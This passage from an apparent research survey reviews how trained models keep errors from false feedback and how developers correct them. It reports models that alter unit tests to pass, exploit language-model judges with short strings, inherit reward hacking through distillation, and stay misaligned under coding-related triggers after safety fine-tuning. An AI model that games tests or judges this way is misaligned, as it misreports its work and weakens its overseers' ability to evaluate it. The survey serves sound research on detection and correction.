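The new preferences corrected many of the reward model's errors. Its scores moved closer to the gold scores with each round, although most methods improved little after the third. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive at similar distances. Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones, probably because this gave it more data. Some overoptimisation remained with every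 method.

A better reward model did not always repair a policy that had learned to exploit an earlier one. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves less for later training to reinforce. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous policy and its starting point helped on average, but did not correct the runs with the worst overoptimisation. Restarting from the original policy each round and training it on the new reward model was the most reliable method.

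These experiments did not include mistaken evaluators, because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition. New comparisons can correct a reward model that overrates a response only if evaluators recognise the response as bad. If all the evaluators mistake confidence for accuracy, every new set of preferences contains that error, and a reward model trained on all the sets learns it more precisely. Restarting from the original policy, which held the trait at 12% in the compounding calculation, would still prevent round-by-round growth, but the reward would favour the trait as much as before.

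## Early errors that remain after the feedback is corrected

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model could fail to recover when training continued on a better one. A Bayesian learner wouldn't have this problem, because each true report shifts its log-odds back by as much as a false one shifted them away. A neural network doesn't add up evidence this way. Its parameters store what it has learned and are also the starting point for further learning, so early training can affect how much it gains from later data.

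Most experiments on this effect used early data that were scarce, incomplete or out of date rather than false. They show what can stop a network from learning from good feedback, but not how often false feedback does so.

### Overfitting to the first experiences

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic. This algorithm stores the robot's experience in a replay buffer and learns from samples of it, normally with one update per step. In one condition, the robot took 100 steps, and the researchers then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of normal training. They call this tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias.

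A robot that runs badly collects poor data, which could explain the failure by itself. To test this, the researchers took all the recorded experience of a robot that had learned badly because its network was updated nine times per step, and gave it to a new, untrained network. The new network quickly approached the best possible performance. The data were good enough, so the old network must have lost the ability to learn from them. More exploration helps a learner that has stopped gathering evidence, but it would not have solved this problem.

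The remedy was to reset the networks periodically, either completely or only in their last layers, while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the average of the middle half of the results rose from 501 to 656 with Soft Actor-Critic, and from 569 to 762 with an algorithm that learns from images. Resets helped little on tasks that the robots already learned reliably. Emptying the buffer at each reset seriously harmed performance because the new network had no stored data to relearn from.

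Resetting a network erases what it learned but leaves the data in the buffer unchanged. If the early feedback was false, the network would learn the same false rewards again unless the trainer first corrected or deleted those records.

### Starting from an earlier solution

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found a related effect in image classification with correct labels. They trained some networks on the full training set from random starting parameters, and others on half the images first and then on the full set, which is called a warm start. In their main example, both kinds fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started networks were less accurate on new images. The table shows accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images.

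| Model and training method | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Logistic regression did only slightly worse because its loss function is bowl-shaped, so training reaches the same solution from any starting point. The earlier theory predicts full recovery in this case once a bias ends.

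For the deeper networks, even a few passes through the first half of the images did harm. Higher learning rates could close the gap, but the networks then seemed to forget the first round and took about as long to train as networks started from scratch. Ash and Adams noticed that the new images produced much larger gradients than the familiar ones, and suggested that this imbalance changes how the network learns.

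Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every parameter by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \text{noise}.$$

In several situations this closed the gap and still saved time. Shrinking usually makes the network less confident without changing its preferred answer. A false belief would therefore probably survive the shrinking, though later evidence could overturn it more easily.

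### Critical periods

Only some early faults do lasting damage. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred CIFAR-10 images by reducing them to 8×8 pixels and enlarging them again. They trained a network on the blurred images for a number of passes, then on sharp ones for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as normal. When they blurred the images for 40 passes at different points in training, the network was most sensitive around pass 30, and a late blur had little or no effect.

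The researchers also tried turning the images upside down and permuting the labels, so that every cat might be labeled "truck". The network quickly recovered from both once the fault ended. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting damage, but less than blurring them.

Early training on blurred images with the right labels does more lasting damage to a network than early training on sharp images with the wrong ones. A network trained to call cats "trucks" still has to learn what cats look like, and can later correct the name in its last layer. Blurred images lack fine detail, so the lower layers of a network trained on them never learn to detect it. Blur also leads the network to recognise objects in a misleading way, which random noise does not.

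Achille and colleagues tried to explain the timing by measuring Fisher information, which indicates how strongly a network's output depends on its parameters. It rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. After training on blurred images, the strongest connections were in the top layer. That strength moved to the middle layers if sharp images arrived early enough, but hardly moved if they arrived late. These findings are correlational, so they don't prove that the loss of flexibility caused the damage. The critical period also appeared in several types of network and with a constant learning rate, so it can't be explained by training having slowed down before the sharp images arrived.

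### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn through long training, even without a particular fault at the start. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model or worse.

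In another test, a network learned 100 classes of image, five at a time. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and it ended 5% less accurate. The most severe case was a simulated ant that learned to walk with PPO. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, although neither the task nor the reward had changed. Since performance can fall in a long run even when the feedback is correct, researchers studying biased feedback need an unbiased run of the same length before they can attribute a decline to the bias.

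In the failing networks, many units had become almost inactive, the rest had become more redundant, and the parameters had grown larger. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. It eliminated the loss of learning ability in the 100-class test and, together with a mild penalty on large parameters, largely prevented it in the ant test. Shrink and perturb also helped, while some standard techniques, such as Adam, made the problem worse.

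Recent work has found the same problem in language models, though in a milder form. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of text each time. At intervals, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. Practice with other languages helped at first, but every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The effect was small and appeared later in larger models. For a model with $P$ parameters, it began after about

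$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.83}$$

rounds of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by about 77%.

When extended to a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss of the ability to learn after 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly fits *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which found that models of that size fine-tuned less well after training on more than 2 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens, and developers have trained models of similar size on more than that. Earlier sections showed that such models still learn readily from fine-tuning, so any loss must be partial.

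The new work also revises the older picture in two ways. Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed together throughout training, so the loss does not require sudden changes in the data. None of the suspected causes explained the loss on its own. For example, inactive units became more common in two of the models the researchers examined closely, but not in the smallest, which had lost the most plasticity. The study did not test resets in language models.

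### Correct labels before noisy ones

Early learning can also protect a network from errors. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on partly random labels first learn patterns that hold across many examples and only later memorise the exceptions. Accuracy on new data therefore rises and then falls as the network fits the wrong labels. Stopping training when this accuracy peaks prevents the network from learning many of the errors.

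For a quadratic loss with learning rate $\eta$ and curvature $a$, training covers a share $1 - (1-\eta a)^t$ of the distance to the final value in $t$ steps. A pattern shared by thousands of examples has a high curvature because they all push the parameters the same way, while the label of a single odd example has a low curvature and is learned more slowly. If the curvatures are 1 and 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the network has learned 99.5% of the shared pattern after 50 steps but only 5% of the odd label. After 3,000 steps, it has learned 95% of the odd label as well.

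This protection depends on the errors being irregular. If the wrong labels follow a simple rule, the network learns that rule early, as it does other shared patterns. Zhang and colleagues' language model learned the altered mathematics answers so quickly that training would have had to stop almost immediately to prevent it.

The same bias toward common patterns could also explain the lasting damage from blurred images. In the noisy-label experiments, the common pattern is correct and the errors are exceptions to it. In the blurred images, the most useful common pattern does not depend on detail, and the network is already organised around it by the time training on sharp images begins. Early stopping is therefore suited to datasets that are representative apart from scattered errors. If the early data are unrepresentative as a whole, starting again on better data is safer.

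### Misbehaviour learned from narrow data

Unlike a network whose earliest training was wrong, a language model that receives false feedback during fine-tuning has already learned from a large amount of other text. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

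Stopping training early can limit these errors. In an example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model misbehaved after 40 steps of training on insecure code, but a model stopped at step 8 had learned the task and still answered other questions normally. In some other cases, developers would have to stop when the model had learned only 75% to 87% of the task.

Clean data can also reverse the misbehaviour quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct responses suppressed it, even when they came from a different subject than the bad ones. The paper makes this claim only for emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the misbehaviour fell sharply after only 40 clean examples, but the corrected model could still be misaligned again. It had seemed resistant to a second attempt at first, but this resistance disappeared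 when the researchers controlled for differences in the data.

This fast reversal fits a 2024 finding by Ji and colleagues that fine-tuned language models drift back towards their original behaviour when further training disturbs what fine-tuning taught them. They attribute the drift to the small amount of fine-tuning data, a few thousand examples compared with the far larger body of text used in the first training stage. If the earlier behaviour was good, as it was before the training on insecure code, this tendency makes correction easier.

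The same tendency can undo good training. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *Persona Features* reports that an internal version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide without any prompting, and that fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this more common. Clean data can therefore make a fault worse if nothing in the data contradicts it.

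### What remains after correction

A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, similar to the context of the insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions noticeably often, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

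When a model trained on insecure code was later trained on helpful conversations, its behaviour in ordinary conversation changed, but it kept some of what it had learned from the code. One likely reason is that the helpful conversations rarely resembled the coding prompts, so training on them did little to change how the model responded to those prompts.

An image classifier can keep an early error even after further training on correct labels. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a network had learned to treat a small patch as a sign of a car. When they added the patch to images of other things, 33.5% of the network's predictions changed, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen the patch in training. Further training on 50 correctly labelled images without the patch reduced that share by only 8.7 percentage points. The network could classify those images correctly without learning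 anything new about the patch.

### Reward hacking inherited from another model

Developers often train a model on the responses of a stronger one, a method called distillation, before they begin reinforcement learning. If the stronger model sometimes cheats, the model trained on its responses can learn to cheat too. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, where two of six models began to cheat after distillation. One of Gupta and Joshi's examples comes from this experiment.

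The model had to solve a Countdown puzzle by completing a small program. The test was in a second file, and the model could edit both. OpenAI's o4-mini, which supplied the example solutions, sometimes altered the test when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed, as developers commonly do. About 190 of these (1.2%) had passed by cheating.

After distillation, all six models almost never cheated, so a simple check at that point would have revealed little. The habit appeared only during reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for passing the test by any method. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B cheated 96% of the time.

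Training can reinforce a habit that is too rare for people to notice. Suppose a model writes eight responses to each of 4,000 puzzles. If it cheats in one response in a thousand, about 32 responses will cheat, and each can earn a reward. If it cheats in one in a million, probably none will. The bad examples may have done their harm by slightly raising a very low rate of cheating, enough for training to reward it.

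Some models resisted learning to cheat partly because few of their training examples contained cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 examples, it went on to cheat about 80% of the time whether 5%, 10% or 20% of them contained cheating. With the original 1.2%, it had cheated less than 20% of the time.

The best evidence that the examples caused the cheating comes from an experiment without them. The researchers deleted the cheating solutions, repeated the distillation and ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model reached a true reward of about 0.78, the highest of any condition they compared.

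The later reward still rewarded cheating, so this did not test recovery under clean feedback. In the closest test to that, the researchers deducted between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward whenever a model cheated. This kept cheating below 20%, and true performance continued to improve. The penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Before any of this training, 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests there involved cheating. After it, the share was 38% without a penalty and 15% with the largest one. An instruction not to alter the tests also reduced cheating, but under the strictest version the model stopped cheating without going back to solving the puzzles, and true performance fell to zero.

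*OPD Before RL* (2026) may describe a second case of inherited hacking. A policy first learned from a teacher's responses written to satisfy a list of criteria. It then went through reinforcement learning on science questions, with a language model judging its answers against such criteria. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for describing their own correctness, structure or length. When the judge regraded the flagged responses with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another policy started with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the model on responses the model has written itself. Only 1.7% of its responses were flagged, and regrading hardly changed its score. Both policies could have exploited the judge, so the difference probably came from how each policy started.

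Deleting bad examples doesn't always stop a model from learning bad behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. This happens mainly between models that share an origin, which may be why filtering was enough in *Countdown-Code*, where the teacher and the students came from different companies.

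### Testing whether the cause is gone

A model can behave well on ordinary questions whether training has removed the cause of an error or only covered it up. The most direct way to tell is to recreate the conditions under which the model learned the error, as the coding prompt and the patch did. Testers also need to compare the model with one that never had the bad training, because some models misbehave under unusual prompts anyway. This check can find only the triggers that testers think to try.

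Another check is to measure how easily the error comes back. *An Emergent Mirage* tested for misalignment by sampling 50 responses to each of eight questions. A model that misbehaves in one response in a thousand has a 67% chance of never misbehaving in those 400 responses, so the test often can't distinguish it from a model that misbehaves once in a million. If both models then receive feedback that raises the log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.1 per step, the first will misbehave half the time after 69 steps and the second after 138. The difference would probably be larger in real reinforcement learning, because rewards can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces.

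To run this test, a developer would take copies of the corrected model and of one that never had the bad training, and train both on the same bad data. If the corrected model picks up the bad behavior faster, some effect of the earlier training remains. If both take equally long, the correction probably did more than suppress the behavior, although a general loss of plasticity could also slow the corrected model. The developer can check for that by teaching both models an unrelated task.

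A learner that doesn't improve under clean feedback needs a different test, which is to train a new network on the same data, as Nikishin and colleagues did with their robot. If the new network learns well, the problem is in the old network and a reset may help. If the new network also fails, the error is still in the data.

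## Correcting an established error

How to remove a false belief from a trained model depends on what the developer already knows. Correcting the update requires knowing the verifier's error rates, and decoupled feedback requires reports from independent positions. Resetting a network helps only if the stored data are sound. Other methods rely on someone who knows where the error is, or on a trustworthy verifier that is too expensive to use all the time. The most ambitious proposals use only the learner's own behaviour during training.

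### Evidence aimed at the error

The search problem in *Stable but Wrong* imitates an automated laboratory looking for the best material. Each candidate is described by five numbers between 0 and 1, and a function hidden from the learner gives its true quality. Region A is broad and easy to find, with a peak quality of 0.7, while region B is narrow and remote, with a peak of 1.0. True quality averages about 0.67 in A and 0.73 in B over the points that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison.

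The learner predicts the quality of untested candidates from the results of similar ones, and uses these predictions to choose what to test next. It began with 32 candidates and tested ten more in each of 30 rounds, 332 in all. In 19 of 20 runs, it ended up ranking A above B and found nothing better than A. The researchers left out the other run, in which the learner found a third good region.

They then gave the learner a few exact measurements at new places and refitted its predictions. The table shows in how many of the 19 runs this corrected the ranking.

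| Where the new measurements were | 1 added | 2 added | 5 added | 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near region B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| At or very close to the centre of B | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Random measurements failed because a small region is hard to hit in five dimensions. If a region is a fifth as wide as the whole space in every dimension, it takes up 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of the space. The chance that any of ten random points will land in it is about 0.3%.

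Very small amounts of targeted evidence did not always correct the error. In one run, the learner preferred B with one added measurement near B, A with two, and B again with five. The correction was also local, as the learner's predictions elsewhere did not improve to match.

Measurements near B might push any learner towards B, even one that correctly prefers A. To check this, the researchers built a second world with the same 332 candidates and the same recorded results, but where A really is better. None of the added measurements changed the ranking in that world.

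In their other correction experiment, the researchers took the image classifier that had learned to treat a small patch as a sign of a car and trained it further on counterexamples. Half of the added images showed other things with the patch, correctly labelled, and the other half showed cars without it. A control group of networks received the same images and labels, but without the patch. Before this further training, adding the patch changed 33.5% of predictions. The table shows how far each kind of training reduced that share.

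| Added images | Reduction with counterexamples | Reduction with the same images, no patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 23.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 27.7 points | 7.8 points |

The reduction in the control group did not grow with the number of added images, so it probably came mostly from the 5,000 replayed training images that the researchers included in every pass. The counterexamples had a separate effect because they were the only images that contradicted the link between the patch and cars.

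Even after 50 counterexamples, the patch still changed about 10% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% in a network that had never trained with it. Accuracy on cars without the patch rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, but half of the added images were such cars, which may explain much of the rise. The same training never lowered overall accuracy by more than one percentage point in networks without the error.

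In both experiments, the researchers created the error themselves, so they knew what to test and what the right answer was. They also chose the 19 runs because each contained the error, so correcting all 19 does not show how often someone could find an unknown error. Zhang and colleagues present the experiments as tests of correction, not of automatic discovery.

### Choosing which labels to buy

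A developer who doesn't know which answers are wrong may still be able to tell which ones are worth checking. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied language models that train on majority votes among their own answers. Providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the paper's method chose the problems, but not when they were picked at random.

The choice of which questions to label affects how many errors remain. The survey cites another study in which the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions. At that rate, 100 questions would have about 26 wrong majority answers. Buying labels for 20 questions at random would replace about five of those answers and leave 21, while buying labels only for questions with wrong answers would replace 20 and leave six.

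Perfect targeting is impossible, because a developer who could recognise every wrong answer would not need to buy labels. A narrow vote is an obvious warning sign, but it misses questions on which the model is confidently wrong. The signs the method used were presumably informative enough to find wrong answers much better than chance. This makes the result more relevant to practice than the patch experiment, although the evidence comes from a single study.

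### A trusted verifier used sparingly

A trusted verifier can correct errors that nobody has located, but using it to check every response may take too many resources. Egashira and colleagues tested a compromise in their arithmetic task, using a perfect verifier on some training steps and a faulty one on the rest.

With errors that had caused plateaus, a trusted verdict on one step in ten was mostly enough to keep true performance from stopping at a low level, though it rose more slowly than in clean training. With the "python" error, the same rate only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took a trusted verdict on every second step.

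As with a trigger that works only some of the time, the outcome seems to depend on whether honest arithmetic can eventually earn more reward than cheating. When one step in ten uses a trusted verdict, a made-up program output earns about 0.9 on average, roughly what arithmetic earns after successful training. When every second step uses one, the made-up output earns only about 0.5. These averages are a rough guide, since the training algorithm compares responses within each step and doesn't average over steps.

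In most cases, the models still learned to include the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false positive rate rose to 100%. A correct answer that begins with "Certainly" gets full reward from both verifiers, so training doesn't discourage the word. Once every response contains it, the faulty verifier gives all responses the same reward, and the model learns only from the trusted steps. If those steps stopped, the model's later mistakes would not reduce its reward.

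The experiment used the trusted verifier from the start of training, so it tested prevention. Recovery after a collapse would probably be harder. With five attempts per question, the collapsed Qwen model found at least one correct answer on only 2.2% of questions, compared with 60.6% for the untrained model. In a training step of 64 questions, a perfect verifier would therefore find a correct answer to reinforce on only one or two, compared with about 39 before training. Restarting from the untrained model would probably be faster than retraining the collapsed one.

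### Repairing the verifier

Developers who know how a policy exploits a verifier can try to repair the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe such a repair for yes-or-no language model judges that had accepted empty responses. They searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on them.

With the repair, the average number of wrongly accepted responses over ten training runs fell from 655 to 42, and the median fell from 168 to 40. A few very bad runs had pulled the original average far above the median. The two were almost equal after the repair, so such runs had disappeared. The repair also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets.

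A new search found other strings that made the repaired judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. The result also comes from one pairing of policy and judge, and a policy trained for longer might find some of the remaining strings by itself. In another study in the survey, researchers trained a judge to reject incomplete responses, which reduced its acceptance of known tricks to 0.1%, but they never used that judge to train a policy.

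Consulting several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluation in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their verdicts were worth about two independent votes.

An audit before training can show which unit tests to repair first. Zhang audited 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of these false positives.

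The audit is less reliable on tasks that the untrained model rarely solves. On one such task, only four of the 16 programs passed the original tests, and all four also passed the additional ones. With so few passing programs, the true share of false positives could have been as high as 60%. During training, more than half of the rewarded programs on this task were false positives.

Repairing tests can also introduce new errors. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected a solution known to be correct. A procedure that ran proposed repairs in an isolated environment did better, fixing 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for \$3.60. In a third study, stricter graders for tool-using agents reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success at their tasks.

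### Inferring reliability from the learner's own dynamics

All these repairs use some source of truth outside the learner. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, try to do without one. They assume that a learner responds differently to reliable and unreliable feedback, and that its internal measurements show the difference. Their Monitor-Trust-Regulator method uses those measurements to set how much the learner learns from each experience (a state, an action, the reward and the next state).

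In reinforcement learning, it works as follows:

1. Every experience starts with a trust of 1, and the learner trains normally.
2. The monitor looks at the 50 most recent updates and computes a few descriptors. These are how far the policy has moved, how consistently it prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates.
3. Every 1,000 steps, the trust estimator sorts the descriptors into two clusters, one stable and one unstable. An experience's trust becomes the probability that its descriptors belong to the stable cluster.
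4. The regulator multiplies the experience's contribution to the next update by its trust.

For an experience $u_t$ with trust $w(u_t)$, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,w(u_t)\,\nabla L(u_t;\theta_t).$$

Suppose the only descriptor is policy movement, which averages 0.01 in the stable cluster and 0.05 in the unstable one. The clusters are equally common, and each has a standard deviation of 0.01. An experience associated with a movement of 0.02 gets a trust of 0.98, while one at 0.03 gets 0.5 and one at 0.035 gets 0.12. The learner never discards an experience completely, so trust can rise again later.

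Trust is meant to change more slowly than the policy. When the researchers recalculated it too often, it followed short-term fluctuations, and when they recalculated it too rarely, it lagged behind real changes in the feedback.

### Trust during and after corruption

The main tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that learns with PPO. In one test, the researchers corrupted rewards during the middle 40% of training by giving each reward a 30% chance of being replaced with a random number. Trust fell, levelled off above zero, and gradually recovered after the corruption ended. In a test with ordinary random noise, which left the average reward unchanged, trust settled at a moderate to high level.

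The researchers call the random replacement rewards systematically misleading, but by the definitions used so far they are closer to random errors. They average zero, so the average observed reward is 0.7 times the true reward. Multiplying every reward by 0.7 does not change which policy is best in HalfCheetah.

A separate comparison measured the robot's performance with the same replacement probability. The average return was 805 without the method and 854 with it, and the worst result rose from 383 to 634. The gain in average return is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so five runs per method can't establish it. The worst result improved more, but a single bad run could account for much of that difference.

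The method did much better when the researchers replaced rewards only in certain states. The average return rose from 1,054 to 1,914. Corrupting rewards only in some states can make some behaviour look better or worse than it is, and a learner can benefit from trusting some states more than others. To find out whether this explains the gain, the researchers would also need to train with the same weighting on clean rewards, because smaller or steadier updates might help PPO even with accurate feedback.

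The most direct test of a consistent error reversed the sign of every reward during the first 30% of training. Trust fell at first and recovered after the rewards became correct, which the researchers take as evidence that early errors need not be permanent. But they report only trust, so the test doesn't show whether the robot itself recovered. Trust could also have changed for other reasons. Policies often change quickly early in training, and the learning rate decreased steadily, which makes later updates smaller and the policy look more stable.

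### Accuracy and internal recovery

Zhang, Yao and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise digits. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, every 3 was labelled 8 and every 5 was labelled 6. The labels were correct after that, and accuracy recovered to about 98%. In this experiment, the researchers monitored the network but did not weight its updates.

The researchers measured the entropy of the network's predictions, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to digit $i$. Entropy is low when the network is confident. It fell quickly while the labels were wrong and stayed low after the researchers corrected them. They conclude that accuracy can recover while the network's internal state remains distorted, and they call this epistemic lock-in.

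The general claim is plausible. The image classifier kept its dependence on the patch even when it could classify ordinary images, and GPT-4o kept some misbehaviour that appeared only with coding prompts. However, entropy is weak evidence for lock-in here, because networks normally become more confident as they learn. A network trained on correct labels throughout would be a useful comparison, because if its entropy is just as low, low entropy is not a sign of damage.

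The researchers also found that entropy distinguished steps with wrong labels from later steps fairly well. Given one random step of each kind, entropy would put them in the right order 81% of the time. But all the wrong labels came at the beginning, so any quantity that tends to fall during training would distinguish the two periods, even if the labels had no effect on it.

Entropy also cannot distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. Suppose the network classifies an image of a 3 and gives one digit a probability of 0.98, dividing the remaining 0.02 equally among the other nine. The entropy is 0.14 whether the favored digit is 3 or 8.

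### When a false signal is consistent

The two worlds of the search problem show that a learner can't always detect an error from its internal signals. The learner had the same 332 results in both worlds, so its predictions, uncertainty and history of updates could be identical, yet its ranking was right in one world and wrong in the other. No monitor using only the learner's internal state could have told the two cases apart.

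Consistently biased feedback can look as coherent as accurate feedback. If a thermostat is set to 70°F and its thermometer reads five degrees too high, the room settles at 65°F and the readings show no sign of a problem. Giving every reading equally less weight wouldn't help. Like a lower learning rate, it would only make the thermostat reach the same wrong temperature more slowly.

Trust can change where a learner settles if some of its feedback is sound. Suppose the thermometer is accurate in 70% of readings and reads five degrees too high in the other 30%. The thermostat's resting point depends on how much it trusts each kind:

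| Trust in accurate readings | Trust in biased readings | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 68.5°F |
| 1 | 0.2 | 69.6°F |
| 0.2 | 1 | 66.6°F |

The second row shows how the method can help, and the third shows how it can do harm. If the biased readings look more coherent than the accurate ones, weighting by coherence moves the thermostat further from its target than weighting all readings equally.

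The method can also slow recovery after a bias has ended. A learner that has settled on a false belief has a stable policy, and the first true feedback disrupts it. The monitor may respond to this disruption by lowering its trust in the new feedback, much as Rabin and Schrag's teacher discounts evidence against the pupil she favours. If a fully trusted update removes 10% of the remaining error, the error halves in about 7 updates. At a trust of 0.2, it halves in about 34 updates. The learner still recovers as long as trust does not fall to zero.

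Zhang, Yao and colleagues do not claim that the method works against an attacker who adapts to it, since internal signals may then carry no information about reliability. This problem also arises without an attacker. The method is more likely to work when errors are irregular, short-lived or limited to a minority of experiences, because the learner can then compare them with sound feedback.

Internal measurements can be more useful when someone specifies what to look for. Gupta and Joshi describe a method for correcting a model that had learned to overwrite its tests. The method uses contrasting pairs of sentences to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with shortcuts, then reduces the advantage of responses that score high on it. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of responses, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same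 direction only when the model was generating responses reduced cheating to 72.3%. The method doesn't require anyone to judge each response, but its developers had to know which kind of shortcut to look for.

The table compares the methods by the knowledge they require and the part of the problem they leave.

| Method | Knowledge required | Error tested | Result | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
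| Targeted measurements | Which region the learner underrates, and true values there | Wrong ranking of two regions | Five measurements corrected all 19 selected runs | Predictions elsewhere did not improve to match |
| Counterexamples | Which cue is false | Reliance on a patch | With 50 images, the patch changed 10% of predictions instead of 33.5% | A clean network changed only 1.2% |
| Targeted labels | Correct answers to 20% of problems, and a hint about where votes fail | Wrong majority votes | Prevented collapse, while random labels did not | Votes still supplied the other labels |
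| Occasional trusted verifier | A verifier without the error | Exploitable false positives | One step in ten turned plateaus into delays, and one in two prevented collapse | The trigger, in most cases |
| Judge repair | Examples of wrongly accepted responses | False positives that policies had exploited | Average count fell from 655 to 42 | New strings succeeded 8.75% to 31% of the time |
| Test repair | A stronger set of tests | Wrong programs that passed weak tests | Repairing 18 suites removed about half of the false positives | The other half |
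| Penalty on an internal shortcut signal | What kind of shortcut to look for, and access to the model's internals | Overwritten tests | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% | The model solved only 12% of problems |
| Monitor-Trust-Regulator | No outside labels, but errors must look less coherent than the truth | Mainly random replacement of rewards | Small average gain with uniform corruption, large gain when it depended on the state | Consistent bias, which can look like sound feedback |
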